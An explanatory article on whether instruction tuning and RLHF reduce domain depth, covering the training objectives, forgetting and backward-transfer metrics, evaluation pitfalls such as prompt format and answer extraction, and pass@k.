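# Do Instruction Tuning and RLHF Trade Domain Depth for Instruction Following and Recall?

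## The training stages and the claim to be tested

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Developers train assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in two parts. In the first, pretraining, the network is trained to predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not consistently respond to a question with an answer. All later training, which turns the base model into an assistant, is called post-training and produces a tuned model.

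Post-training makes models much easier to use, but it is less clear whether it also makes them worse at anything. One specific worry is that training a model to follow general users' instructions and answer their quick factual questions reduces its depth in fields like medicine or law. Judging this claim requires some understanding of what each training stage optimises, because every stage adjusts the same weights, the billions of numbers that make up the network.

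### How an assistant is made

The Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI are a good example of pretraining because the institute published the data and the intermediate models along with the finished ones. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text, then 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on material such as maths, code and question answering, then a shorter stage of training on long documents. The model is trained to put high probability on the token that actually came next, whether the text is a pharmacology textbook or a forum rant.

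Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example of what this produces. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to Jeb Bush, an executive order, an internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same model, gives the name, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops. Both outputs contain the fact, but the text around it differs.

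Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning or SFT, is usually the first step from one to the other. The data are pairs: an instruction and a good answer to it. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later assistants, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 training prompts, with answers by hired labelers. Two years later Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, used roughly 940,000, and other models had written many of the answers. Training minimises this loss:

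$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of training pairs, $x$ for an instruction and $y$ for its answer, which is $|y|$ tokens long. $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before it. $\pi_\theta(\cdot)$ is the probability the model gives to $y_t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the training pairs. A token given probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. This is the pretraining loss on new data, except that developers leave the instruction's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to produce answers and not to predict questions. The trained model replies in the expected format and stops when the answer is complete. However, the loss is crude because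 it compares the model with one particular answer and penalizes a different answer that is just as good.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on whole answers instead. Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between four and nine model outputs for the same prompt and had them rank the lot. From rankings on about 33,000 prompts they trained a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training pushes the numbers to match the rankings: under the usual formula, two answers with equal scores have an even chance of winning a comparison, and a lead of 2 points corresponds to winning about 88% of the time. The assistant then writes answers to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the score. Rafailov, Sharma and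 colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the standard objective, which in slightly expanded notation is:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is now a set of prompts without answers, and $y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ means that the model being trained generates the answer. $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score, where $\phi$ denotes the reward model's weights. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities over answers have moved from the copy's, and is zero when the two agree exactly. $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes that divergence. A larger $\beta$ keeps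 the model closer to its starting point but leaves it less room to increase the reward.

The objective includes the penalty because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it was trained on. The penalty also limits other kinds of drift, but only partly. The frozen copy is normally the instruction-tuned model, so the penalty does not restore what instruction tuning removed from the base model. The objective also averages over the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$, so if $\mathcal{D}$ contains no questions about tax law, it does not directly measure how far the model has moved on tax law.

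The human feedback in RLHF can now be fairly indirect. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, takes its scores from a published reward model and collects no new human labels.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, reaches for the same objective with less machinery. The data are triples: a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the best possible solution to the RLHF objective has a known form, which one can rearrange to express the reward through the model's own probabilities. The one awkward term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt go head to head. That leaves an ordinary loss with no separate reward model:

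$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w-g_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $g_w$ is the preferred answer's gain, meaning its log probability under the model in training minus its log probability under the frozen copy. $g_l$ is the rejected answer's gain, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the triples. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's gain increases relative to the rejected answer's. Basic DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, whereas in RLHF the model keeps generating new answers as it changes.

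The last kind of training, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, replaces the learned reward model with a program that checks each answer, by comparing a final number with the known solution or by counting the paragraphs in a reply. Lambert and colleagues kept the RLHF objective but gave a fixed reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, on about 30,000 prompts in mathematics and precise instruction following. The KL penalty is optional, and the Olmo 3 recipe omits it. If training goes to plan, the model gets checkable tasks right more often.

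*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) slightly oversimplifies when it says that supervised tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning against a program teaches judgment. About a third of the supervised prompts in Tülu 3 are mathematics problems with worked solutions, which teach more than form.

*WildTrace* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three usual ingredients of current post-training, but recipes vary a lot in the order and number of rounds. Post-training is also short compared with the training before it. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 spent about 47 days in pretraining and its follow-up stages and about 9 in post-training. That ratio is weak evidence of how much post-training can change a model, and Lambert expects post-training's share of computing to keep growing.

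### Recall, instruction following and depth

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers often report an average over many benchmarks, but an average is little help here because a gain in instruction following can hide a loss of domain depth. A model that scores 80 on instruction following and 40 on medicine has the same average as one that scores 60 on both. Checking for lost depth therefore requires the benchmark profile, which is the pattern of scores across tests.

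Factual recall means producing a fact from the model's weights, without documents or a search engine. For example, a model might be asked who was president of the United States in 2006, a question with a short answer that it either produces or doesn't.

Instruction following means meeting the explicit requirements of a request, such as explaining how a vaccine works in exactly three paragraphs. This kind of test is popular because a simple program can count the paragraphs, but a reply that gets the immunology completely wrong can still get full marks. Whether a reply did what the user meant is a broader question that a human or another model has to judge.

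Domain depth means specialised knowledge and problem solving within one field. A medical example is estimating the creatinine clearance of a 70-year-old man who weighs 72 kg and has a serum creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL. The usual formula, Cockcroft-Gault, gives about 47 mL/min. A model can fail by misremembering the formula, making an arithmetic error, or applying the correction meant for women.

Only one of those failures is a failure of recall, so the two skills overlap but are not the same. The labels on published tests don't separate them consistently. Lambert and colleagues classify MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and professional subjects, as a test of knowledge recall. They put PopQA, which asks for short facts about people, places and works, in the same category. Someone else could reasonably call MMLU's law and medicine questions a test of domain depth. One paper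 could therefore report a drop on MMLU as lost recall, while another reports it as lost expertise.

### Three claims in one question

This sort of loss is known as an "alignment tax". Ouyang and colleagues use the term when training a model to behave as people want lowers its performance on other tasks. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as the model's score on a set of general tests before post-training minus its score on the same tests afterwards, so a positive number means a loss.

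The subtraction is harmless enough. The word "tax" is not, because a tax is something one has to pay. Ouyang and colleagues use it both ways themselves, in one place for any drop under the default training procedure and in another only for a drop that would remain after attempts to remove it. It helps to pull the question apart into claims of rising strength:

1. Some scores fall after post-training.
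2. Post-training caused the fall.
3. The fall is the price of the gains, so that no available recipe avoids it.

Testing the first claim requires giving the same questions to a base model and the tuned model made from it, then reporting the results for each test separately. A fair comparison is hard because a base model has no chat format to answer in. Each test also needs enough questions. On a 200-question exam, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 3 points, so a 2-point drop could easily be due to chance.

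Testing the second claim requires holding everything except post-training fixed. Comparing one company's base model with another's assistant doesn't do this, because the two differ in size and pretraining data. Even comparing a base model with its own post-trained version doesn't show which stage caused a change, so a better design tests the model after each stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studies the variety of outputs, but its set-up would suit this question. It uses 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints, made up of one base model and twelve descendants. Six descendants come from two sequences of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and the other six went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. If a medical score dropped at the SFT stage but held up in the models that skipped it, SFT would be the most likely cause. Retraining with one ingredient changed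 would give stronger evidence.

The midtraining data for Olmo 3, a recent model, already include instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. Comparing a base model like this with its post-trained version may therefore understate the total effect of training on instructions.

The third claim covers every possible training recipe, and nobody can try them all. A single recipe that delivers the gains without the loss would refute it, while many failed recipes would only make it more believable. The useful evidence comes from plotting many training runs on one chart, with the gain on one axis and the loss on the other. The Pareto frontier consists of the runs that no other run beats on one axis without doing worse on the other. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) draws separate frontiers for SFT and DPO, using six checkpoints from each training run. Its axes track shifts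 among values such as power, rather than exam scores, but claim 3 needs the same kind of chart, with instruction following on one axis and, say, clinical calculation on the other. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring gains and losses together and warns against assuming that the loss is unavoidable.

If post-training trades domain depth for instruction following and recall, depth should fall while the other two rise. If recall also falls, "trade" is the wrong word for what happened to it. The prediction is at least plausible, because the Tülu 3 prompt collection's categories include knowledge recall, precise instruction following, mathematics and coding, but not medicine or law. The missing categories are a reason to measure whether depth falls in those fields, but they don't show that it does.

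### Choosing between a base, a tuned and a specialised model

A hospital that wants a model to help with dosing questions could use a tuned general model off the shelf, post-train a base model itself, which requires money and expertise, or use a model that someone has already specialised for medicine. Olmo 3 allows some of these options to be compared because the release includes the base model, a version tuned for long step-by-step reasoning, a version tuned for short direct replies, and versions trained from the base model with reinforcement learning only.

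The best option depends on the strongest claim the evidence supports. If medical scores don't fall, the off-the-shelf assistant is the easy choice. If they fall because of some avoidable feature of the usual training recipe, the hospital has a reason to change the recipe and start from the base model or a checkpoint partway through post-training. If the third claim is true, a better recipe won't help, and it makes sense to use two models, a specialist for the dosing and a generalist for the letters.

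The question also matters to developers. When building Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues first trained models specialised in mathematics to see how high the scores could go, then adjusted the general data mix to bring the all-round model closer to those scores. Some newer recipes train a separate expert model for each area, then train a single final model to imitate them all. Lambert counts nine experts behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4. Developers using either approach assume that one model can hold most of what the specialists have learned.

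An alignment tax is also a safety concern. Ouyang and colleagues worried that it gives people a reason to prefer models that are more capable but less aligned. A hospital that removes post-training to regain a few points of clinical accuracy may also lose the model's trained refusals and its honesty about uncertainty.

Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, one of the strongest open models of its size when Olmo 3 appeared, has no released base model. Without one, outsiders can measure how good the assistant is at medicine but not how post-training changed that ability.

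## Measuring gains and losses between a base model and its tuned version

The simplest paired comparison gives a base model and its tuned version the same exam and subtracts one score from the other. Suppose the exam has 100 questions and the score goes from 70 to 72. That looks like a small improvement with no harm done. But both models answered the same questions, so it is possible to check which answers changed:

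| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 58 | 12 |
| **Wrong before** | 14 | 16 |

The tuned model missed 12 questions that the base model had answered correctly and correctly answered 14 that the base model had missed. The average would be the same if the tuned model had gained two correct answers and lost none. The difference would matter a great deal to a hospital if the 12 lost answers were about drug doses and the 14 gained were about films.

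The rise of 2 in the table is also poor evidence of improvement. Twenty-six answers changed, and if each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the gap between gains and losses would typically be about 5 (the square root of 26). When answers change this often, an exam needs about 2,600 questions to bring the standard error of the net change down to 1 point.

### Counting changed answers

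Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, applied this kind of table to nearly 30 pairs of models. They argue that facts aren't interchangeable: a model that learns one US president and forgets another has still forgotten one. Their name for a right answer that turns wrong is forgetting, and a wrong answer that turns right is backward transfer. As shares of all $N$ questions, these are:

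$$F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=1,\;a_i^{\text{post}}=0\}\qquad BT=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=0,\;a_i^{\text{post}}=1\}$$

Here $a_i^{\text{pre}}$ is 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly before the training step and 0 if it doesn't, $a_i^{\text{post}}$ is the same measure after the step, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the example, $F$ is 12% and $BT$ is 14%, so the average score rises by $BT-F$, or 2 points.

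Neither name is literal, since the model may still know a lost answer but no longer give it, and a gained answer may be old knowledge that has become easier to retrieve. Papers also differ in what they divide by. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) divides the losses by the number of initially correct answers, so the same 12 losses give 12/70, or 17%.

Multiple-choice exams add a complication, because a lucky guess that later turns into an unlucky one looks like forgetting. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the $k$ options. Random picks are wrong $k-1$ times for every time they are right, so the share of lucky answers is the share of wrong answers divided by $k-1$. If $\bar a$ is the average accuracy, a question goes from a lucky hit to a miss this often:

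$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,\big(1-\bar a^{\text{post}}\big)\qquad F_{\text{true}}=\max\big(F-F_{\text{chance}},\,0\big)$$

If accuracy on a four-option exam falls from 80% to 70% and no wrong answer became right, raw forgetting is 10 points. The base model got 20% of the questions wrong, which implies that it guessed another 6.7% (0.20/3) correctly. The tuned model gets 30% wrong, so chance accounts for (0.20/3) × 0.30 = 0.02, or 2 points of the raw forgetting, leaving 8. Both the conference version and the one that Harmon and colleagues released in October 2025 give "about 6%" for this example, but the correct result from their formula is 8 points.

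The chance term for backward transfer equals the same product, so the correction normally subtracts the same amount from the losses and the gains and does not affect the net change.

Harmon and colleagues also report a ceiling for each result, since a model can't forget what it never knew. The most it can lose is its accuracy with the lucky hits removed:

$$F_{\max}=\max\!\left(\frac{k\,\bar a^{\text{pre}}-1}{k-1},\,0\right)$$

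For the 80% model this is 73.3%, so a loss of 8 points is about 11% of the model's original knowledge. The ceiling for backward transfer uses the same formula, but with the accuracy after training.

The chance correction is probably too small, though. Consider the case where post-training leaves the 80% model unchanged. Under the know-or-guess assumption, 73.3% of its answers are known and 26.7% are guesses. If it makes new guesses on the second test, 5% of all questions go from right to wrong (26.7% × 1/4 × 3/4). The formula subtracts only 1.3 points, so it reports 3.7 points of forgetting when there was none. The correction is too small because the formula treats a question the model guessed on as no more likely than any other to be answered wrong on the second test.

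Real models often repeat the same wrong answer instead of guessing afresh on every question, so the leftover is likely to be smaller in practice. INTELLECT-2, whose extra reinforcement learning barely moved its scores, showed 1.3 points of forgetting and 1.4 of backward transfer, which gives a rough idea of the leftover's size. Harmon and colleagues also counted only the questions on which two runs of the same model agreed, and the overall trends stayed the same. Differences of a point or two in their results still don't mean much.

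### Results from nearly 30 pairs of models

Harmon and colleagues list 12 benchmarks in the study's main text and 18 in its appendix, which adds six sets of maths problems with written answers. They divided the benchmarks into about 100 smaller tests by subject, then sorted these into nine groups for comparisons involving a base model. They gave base models a few example questions with answers to show the format, but gave tuned models no examples, only an instruction to reason step by step and finish with a line giving the letter of the answer. They ran every model on every test at least three times, sampling tokens with some randomness.

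The totals below are in percentage points, after the correction for guessing. "Instruct" is the usual label for a developer's general assistant. A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers.

| Training step | Models | Forgetting | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining on one field | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B–32B | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Base to instruct | Qwen2.5, 3B–32B | 6.7–8.5 | 8.2–11.0 |
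| | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B–32B | 8.4–13.0 | 7.4–9.3 |
| | Llama 3.1, 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Base to reasoning model | QwQ and three DeepSeek-R1 distillations | 5.4–9.3 | 10.0–15.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, 7B | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Instruct to reasoning model, little data | s1.1 and LIMO, 7B–32B | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Instruct to reasoning model, much data | INTELLECT-2, 32B | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| | OpenThinker, three versions | 2.9–12.6 | 5.3–9.7 |
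| | OpenMath2 and two Nemotron code models | 14.9–28.8 | 4.2–6.7 |

Qwen2.5 is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 3B means 3 billion weights. General base models usually gained more than they lost when tuned into assistants or reasoning models. The Coder models lost more than they gained at every size. The worst results came from heavy training on maths or code alone. OpenMath2, for example, lost 28.8 of a possible 54.5 points. Reasoning models trained on a broader mix generally did better.

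Some of those large losses come from how the answer was formatted. When the options were numbers, code-reasoning models sometimes replied with the number instead of the letter, and others put the answer inside a Python program. Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct sometimes produced stray text in several languages.

The base-to-instruct step, which Harmon and colleagues call instruction tuning, also includes preference training for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. These rows therefore measure post-training as a whole and don't show which part of it caused a loss. Among the reasoning models, supervised training and reinforcement learning gave similar results, but this is weak evidence that the method makes no difference, because the two groups also differ in starting model, size and data.

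The Qwen2.5 models are the most useful for separating kinds of ability, because the same family appears at four sizes. Each cell gives forgetting first, then backward transfer:

| Group | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 8.5 / 10.5 | 8.2 / 11.0 | 8.0 / 8.9 | 6.7 / 8.2 |
| Knowledge | 6.8 / 13.3 | 15.0 / 7.5 | 23.4 / 5.1 | 15.3 / 7.7 |
| Culture | 11.7 / 7.9 | 16.5 / 5.2 | 14.0 / 5.3 | 15.2 / 3.0 |
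| Liberal arts | 8.7 / 7.2 | 6.6 / 5.7 | 5.3 / 5.6 | 5.3 / 4.6 |
| Science and technology | 6.5 / 11.4 | 5.4 / 11.9 | 4.5 / 10.4 | 4.4 / 9.5 |
| Common sense | 7.0 / 10.8 | 5.4 / 17.5 | 3.9 / 8.7 | 3.7 / 7.5 |
| Language | 8.7 / 7.7 | 9.2 / 8.3 | 9.5 / 7.2 | 8.6 / 8.3 |
| Logic | 10.9 / 10.2 | 8.4 / 14.6 | 5.5 / 13.3 | 4.6 / 9.0 |
| Maths, multiple choice | 7.7 / 18.9 | 4.2 / 19.0 | 6.2 / 17.8 | 4.5 / 15.9 |
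| Maths, written answers | 2.5 / 14.9 | 2.6 / 18.7 | 2.8 / 21.6 | 3.9 / 18.6 |

Total forgetting falls slightly as models get larger. Larger models have more right answers to lose, so forgetting falls more steeply as a share of the maximum possible, from 17% at 3B to 9% at 32B. In the knowledge group, however, losses more than triple between 3B and 14B, then fall to 15.3 points at 32B.

The paper contradicts itself about backward transfer, which rises with model size according to one paragraph on instruction tuning but falls according to the same section's summary. In the Qwen2.5 totals, it rises slightly from 3B to 7B and then falls. The Coder models follow the same pattern (7.4, 9.3, 8.6 and 7.6). Some decline is expected because a stronger base model leaves fewer wrong answers to correct.

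The knowledge row does not prove that tuning destroys facts, because only its two MMLU subjects, "miscellaneous" and "global facts", are much of a test of recall. The rest of the group is an object-counting task and a reading test based on short stories. The culture group consists of two tasks, one about sport and one about recommending films.

The s1.1 results are another reason for doubt. These models are Qwen2.5 assistants trained briefly on a small set of reasoning examples. At 32B, accuracy on the knowledge group (with lucky hits removed) was 69.4% for the base model, 61.3% for the assistant and 71.2% for s1.1. At 7B the scores were 58.4%, 52.5% and 59.3%, and at 14B s1.1 recovered most of the loss. Such brief training on reasoning can hardly have retaught the models a list of global facts, so most of the missing ability must still have been there. Accuracy on culture did not recover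 in the same way. At 32B it fell from 78.9% for the base model to 62.1% for the assistant and 56.7% for s1.1.

The science and technology group, which includes clinical knowledge and professional medicine, gained roughly twice as much as it lost. The liberal arts group, which includes professional law, gained about as much as it lost. Neither result looks like a general loss of depth. However, nearly all of these questions come from MMLU, where the base models answered directly while the tuned models reasoned first. The extra reasoning may explain part of the gain in science, and it could be hiding a loss in law.

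### When the test causes the change

That difference in prompting is one of many ways an evaluation can create a gain or a loss, because base models and assistants are designed for different inputs. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026) gives base models a statement to complete and tuned models a direct question. If a tuned model has a chat template (fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's), the question goes inside it. Using identical text for both models can put the tuned model at a disadvantage, even though it sounds fairer. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) used the same prompts throughout its main experiment as a control, then retested 21 tuned models with questions in their own templates to address this possible disadvantage.

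A model's native chat template isn't always the best choice. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on the same 200 maths questions with and without the template. All six were less accurate with it, usually by a lot. A cleaner design tests both the base and tuned models with plain text and with the chat template, as *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) does. If a gap between the models disappears when the format changes, the format caused it.

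Examples in the prompt matter even more to a base model. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question, while a few-shot prompt begins with solved examples. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) found that three worked examples raised the accuracy of the base version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, by 20 to 54 points. A study that left out the examples could report that entire gain as a benefit of post-training. Leaving them out can also exaggerate losses. When Harmon and colleagues gave code-specialised base models a zero-shot chat prompt, the models appeared to have forgotten a great deal, but much of the apparent loss disappeared once the prompt included examples.

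Multiple-choice exams have a further problem, which is deciding what counts as the model's answer. One common method never lets the model write anything. It compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token and takes the highest. This suits a base model that has just read "Answer:", but an assistant may want to start with "The correct option is", in which case the letter probabilities say little about what it would go on to write. *Look at the Text* (2024) scored four tuned models on MMLU both ways:

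| Model | By first-token probability | By written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 30.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 34.9 | 43.1 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |

Random guessing scores 25, so the first method makes Gemma appear to have almost no knowledge, although the weights are the same in both columns. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token scores are also more sensitive to the prompt's wording and more biased by an option's position or letter. If post-training changes a model's bias towards option A, its score can change even if its knowledge doesn't. Repeating the test with the options shuffled reveals this bias.

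Written answers avoid that problem but need a program to find the answer in the text. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) shows how much errors in this step can distort scores. Its experiments fine-tuned reasoning models to reason in Greek. All 12 fine-tuned models it compared scored lower on common sense, by 3.0 points, which looked like forgetting. Asking the same questions in a tightly constrained answer format turned the loss into a gain of 1.7 points.

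Tuned models often lost points because their replies left out the requested answer line. One released model, built on Qwen, scored 83.3% on maths against 92.9% for its starting model. Among replies that ended with the requested line, the scores were 95.8% and 96.0%. On common sense, the same filter cut the gap from 6.6 points to 4.0, so some of the loss there may be real. The filter is an imperfect control because a model may be more likely to leave out the line on hard questions. Random variation in training could also explain the remaining gap, since three runs of one recipe that differed only in random seed had scores up to 7.7 points apart.

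Harmon and colleagues checked for extraction errors by having a second language model read the answers. This reduced the measured losses of a few outliers, mainly Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, but didn't change the general pattern. Extraction errors therefore don't explain their results as a whole, though they can invalidate a comparison between two models.

Refusals are the last common source of measurement error. An exam counts "I can't give medical advice" as wrong, just like an incorrect dose. A refusal may well make the model less useful to a doctor, but it's a different problem from getting the dose wrong. *CapTrack* (2026) therefore separately scores what a model can do, what it is willing to do and how well it carries out the request. After instruction tuning on legal material, Qwen models scored 0.9% lower on its measure of how fully models respond, Llama models 14.1% lower and Gemma models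 18.5% lower. A benchmark that requires complete answers would record some of that drop as lost legal knowledge.

### Allowing several attempts

All of these scores depend on one answer per question. Researchers who want to know what a model can do at all often use pass@k instead, which counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts is correct. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then for that problem:

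$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 5%, one attempt usually fails but 100 attempts succeed 99.4% of the time. In practice, evaluators draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate pass@k from the chance that a random choice of $k$ would miss them all:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For example, if two out of ten answers are correct, the estimated pass@5 is 78%. The measure is useless for ordinary multiple choice, since ten random guesses among four options include the right one 94% of the time.

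In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of hard maths and science problems, a 32B base model led its trained version by about 9% at 128 attempts. Luck doesn't seem to explain the base models' lead. Among the hardest grade-school problems that each model solved, the researchers found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 and 23 of the trained model's 25. They concluded that this kind of training narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

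A tuned model can have a lower pass@10 than its base model without having lost any knowledge. Suppose a base model knows two methods and picks between them at random. The first method solves only problem A and the second solves only problem B, so the model gets each problem right half the time. Training then teaches it always to use the first method, so it always solves A and never solves B. Its pass@1 is 50% before and after, but its pass@10 falls from 99.9% to 50%. The second method could still be in the weights, and a prompt that began with it might get the model to use it again.

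There is some evidence that tuned models keep alternatives they hardly ever use. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that, on grade-school maths problems, the tuned version of Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely first token a probability of 0.995. Forcing the model to start with one of the next 19 most likely tokens barely changed its accuracy. However, the test varied only the first token rather than the full method, and the problems were easy.

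Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, add that a fall in average pass@k can conceal gains on individual problems. They trained a 7B maths model for 20 epochs. Between the fifth epoch and the last, pass@1 on two hard benchmarks went from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable within 256 attempts. When they updated the model only on problems it had not yet solved, pass@256 rose above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. The narrowing therefore depends at least partly on the training method. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also tracks which problems become solvable or unsolvable within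 256 attempts, a better test than comparing two averages.

The crossover can also run in the opposite direction. In one category of tool-use tasks, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found the base model ahead with one attempt, at 36.3% against 33.5%. With 64 attempts, the model trained by reinforcement learning led by about 4 points.

A model's answers can become more or less varied while its pass@k stays the same. Pass@k depends only on the chance that an answer is right, so ten copies of one correct solution count the same as ten different correct solutions. In *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 assistant in two ways. Reinforcement learning made its answers less varied, and fine-tuning on its own shortest correct solutions made them more varied, but pass@32 on grade-school maths was about 97% for both.

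The results on harder problems show why the comparison has to include the starting model. With one attempt, the reinforcement-learning version beat the fine-tuned version, but the starting model scored above both. Its lead over the fine-tuned version was about 3 points and statistically clear for up to four attempts, while its lead over the reinforcement-learning version could have been chance.

### A protocol for a fair paired comparison

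A hospital or researcher with access to both models could avoid most of these errors as follows:

1. **Pair the models.** Test the base model and the tuned model made from it, along with any checkpoints from between the training stages. Comparing two tuned models with each other doesn't show whether either one improved.
2. **Vary the format.** Try both models with plain text and with the chat template, and with and without examples. Allow both the same room to reason. Choose each model's main prompt on separate practice questions, then publish the other results too.
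3. **Score the written answer.** Shuffle the options, use the same extraction method for both models, and read a sample of the replies by hand. Count refusals and missing answers separately from wrong ones.
4. **Keep the result for every question.** Report forgetting, backward transfer and the net change for each subject, with the number of questions and the ceiling. List the tasks behind any label such as "knowledge".
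5. **Measure the noise.** Run the base model twice with different random seeds and count the changes between its own two sets of answers. Only forgetting beyond that level needs an explanation. To put a margin of error on the net change, resample whole questions and keep each question's before and after results together.
6. **Use pass@k for a separate question.** Report pass@1 for what a user will get from a single reply. Add larger values of $k$ only for problems that are hard to guess, with the same sampling settings for both models, and look at which problems each one solves.
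7. **Retrain if the claim is about a recipe.** Repeated tests of one finished model don't reveal how much its training run owed to luck. That takes several runs with different seeds.

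## What instruction tuning adds and removes

Instruction tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. The base model can already predict many of the tokens in those answers, so the biggest changes come from the tokens it would not have predicted. These often concern the form of an answer more than its facts.

### One example through training

Suppose the training data contain the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The base model's pretraining text included many lists of quiz questions, so after this question it gives a high probability to a new line and another question. For three tokens in the training answer, its probabilities might look like this:

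| Token | Probability before training | Loss | Upward push |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.10 | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| "Canberra" | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| End-of-answer marker | 0.02 | 3.9 | 0.98 |

The last column comes from the derivative of the loss. At each position the network computes a raw score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities $p_v$. If the correct token is $y_t$, training pushes each score by an amount proportional to:

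$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_v}=\mathbf{1}\{v=y_t\}-p_v$$

Training raises the correct token's score by more if its probability was low, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability. The score of the new line that would have started another quiz question therefore falls the most. The score of "Canberra" barely changes because the base model already gave that answer a high probability.

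Repetition makes the difference larger. In nearly every example, the answer starts immediately and ends with the same marker, so thousands of updates push the weights in a similar direction, while perhaps only one example mentions Canberra. Tone also changes quickly because polite openings and tidy lists recur across topics. Whether the model answers or refuses depends heavily on its first few tokens ("The" or "I can't"), so a fairly small number of examples can change that too. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier work in which format and style stopped improving after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more data.

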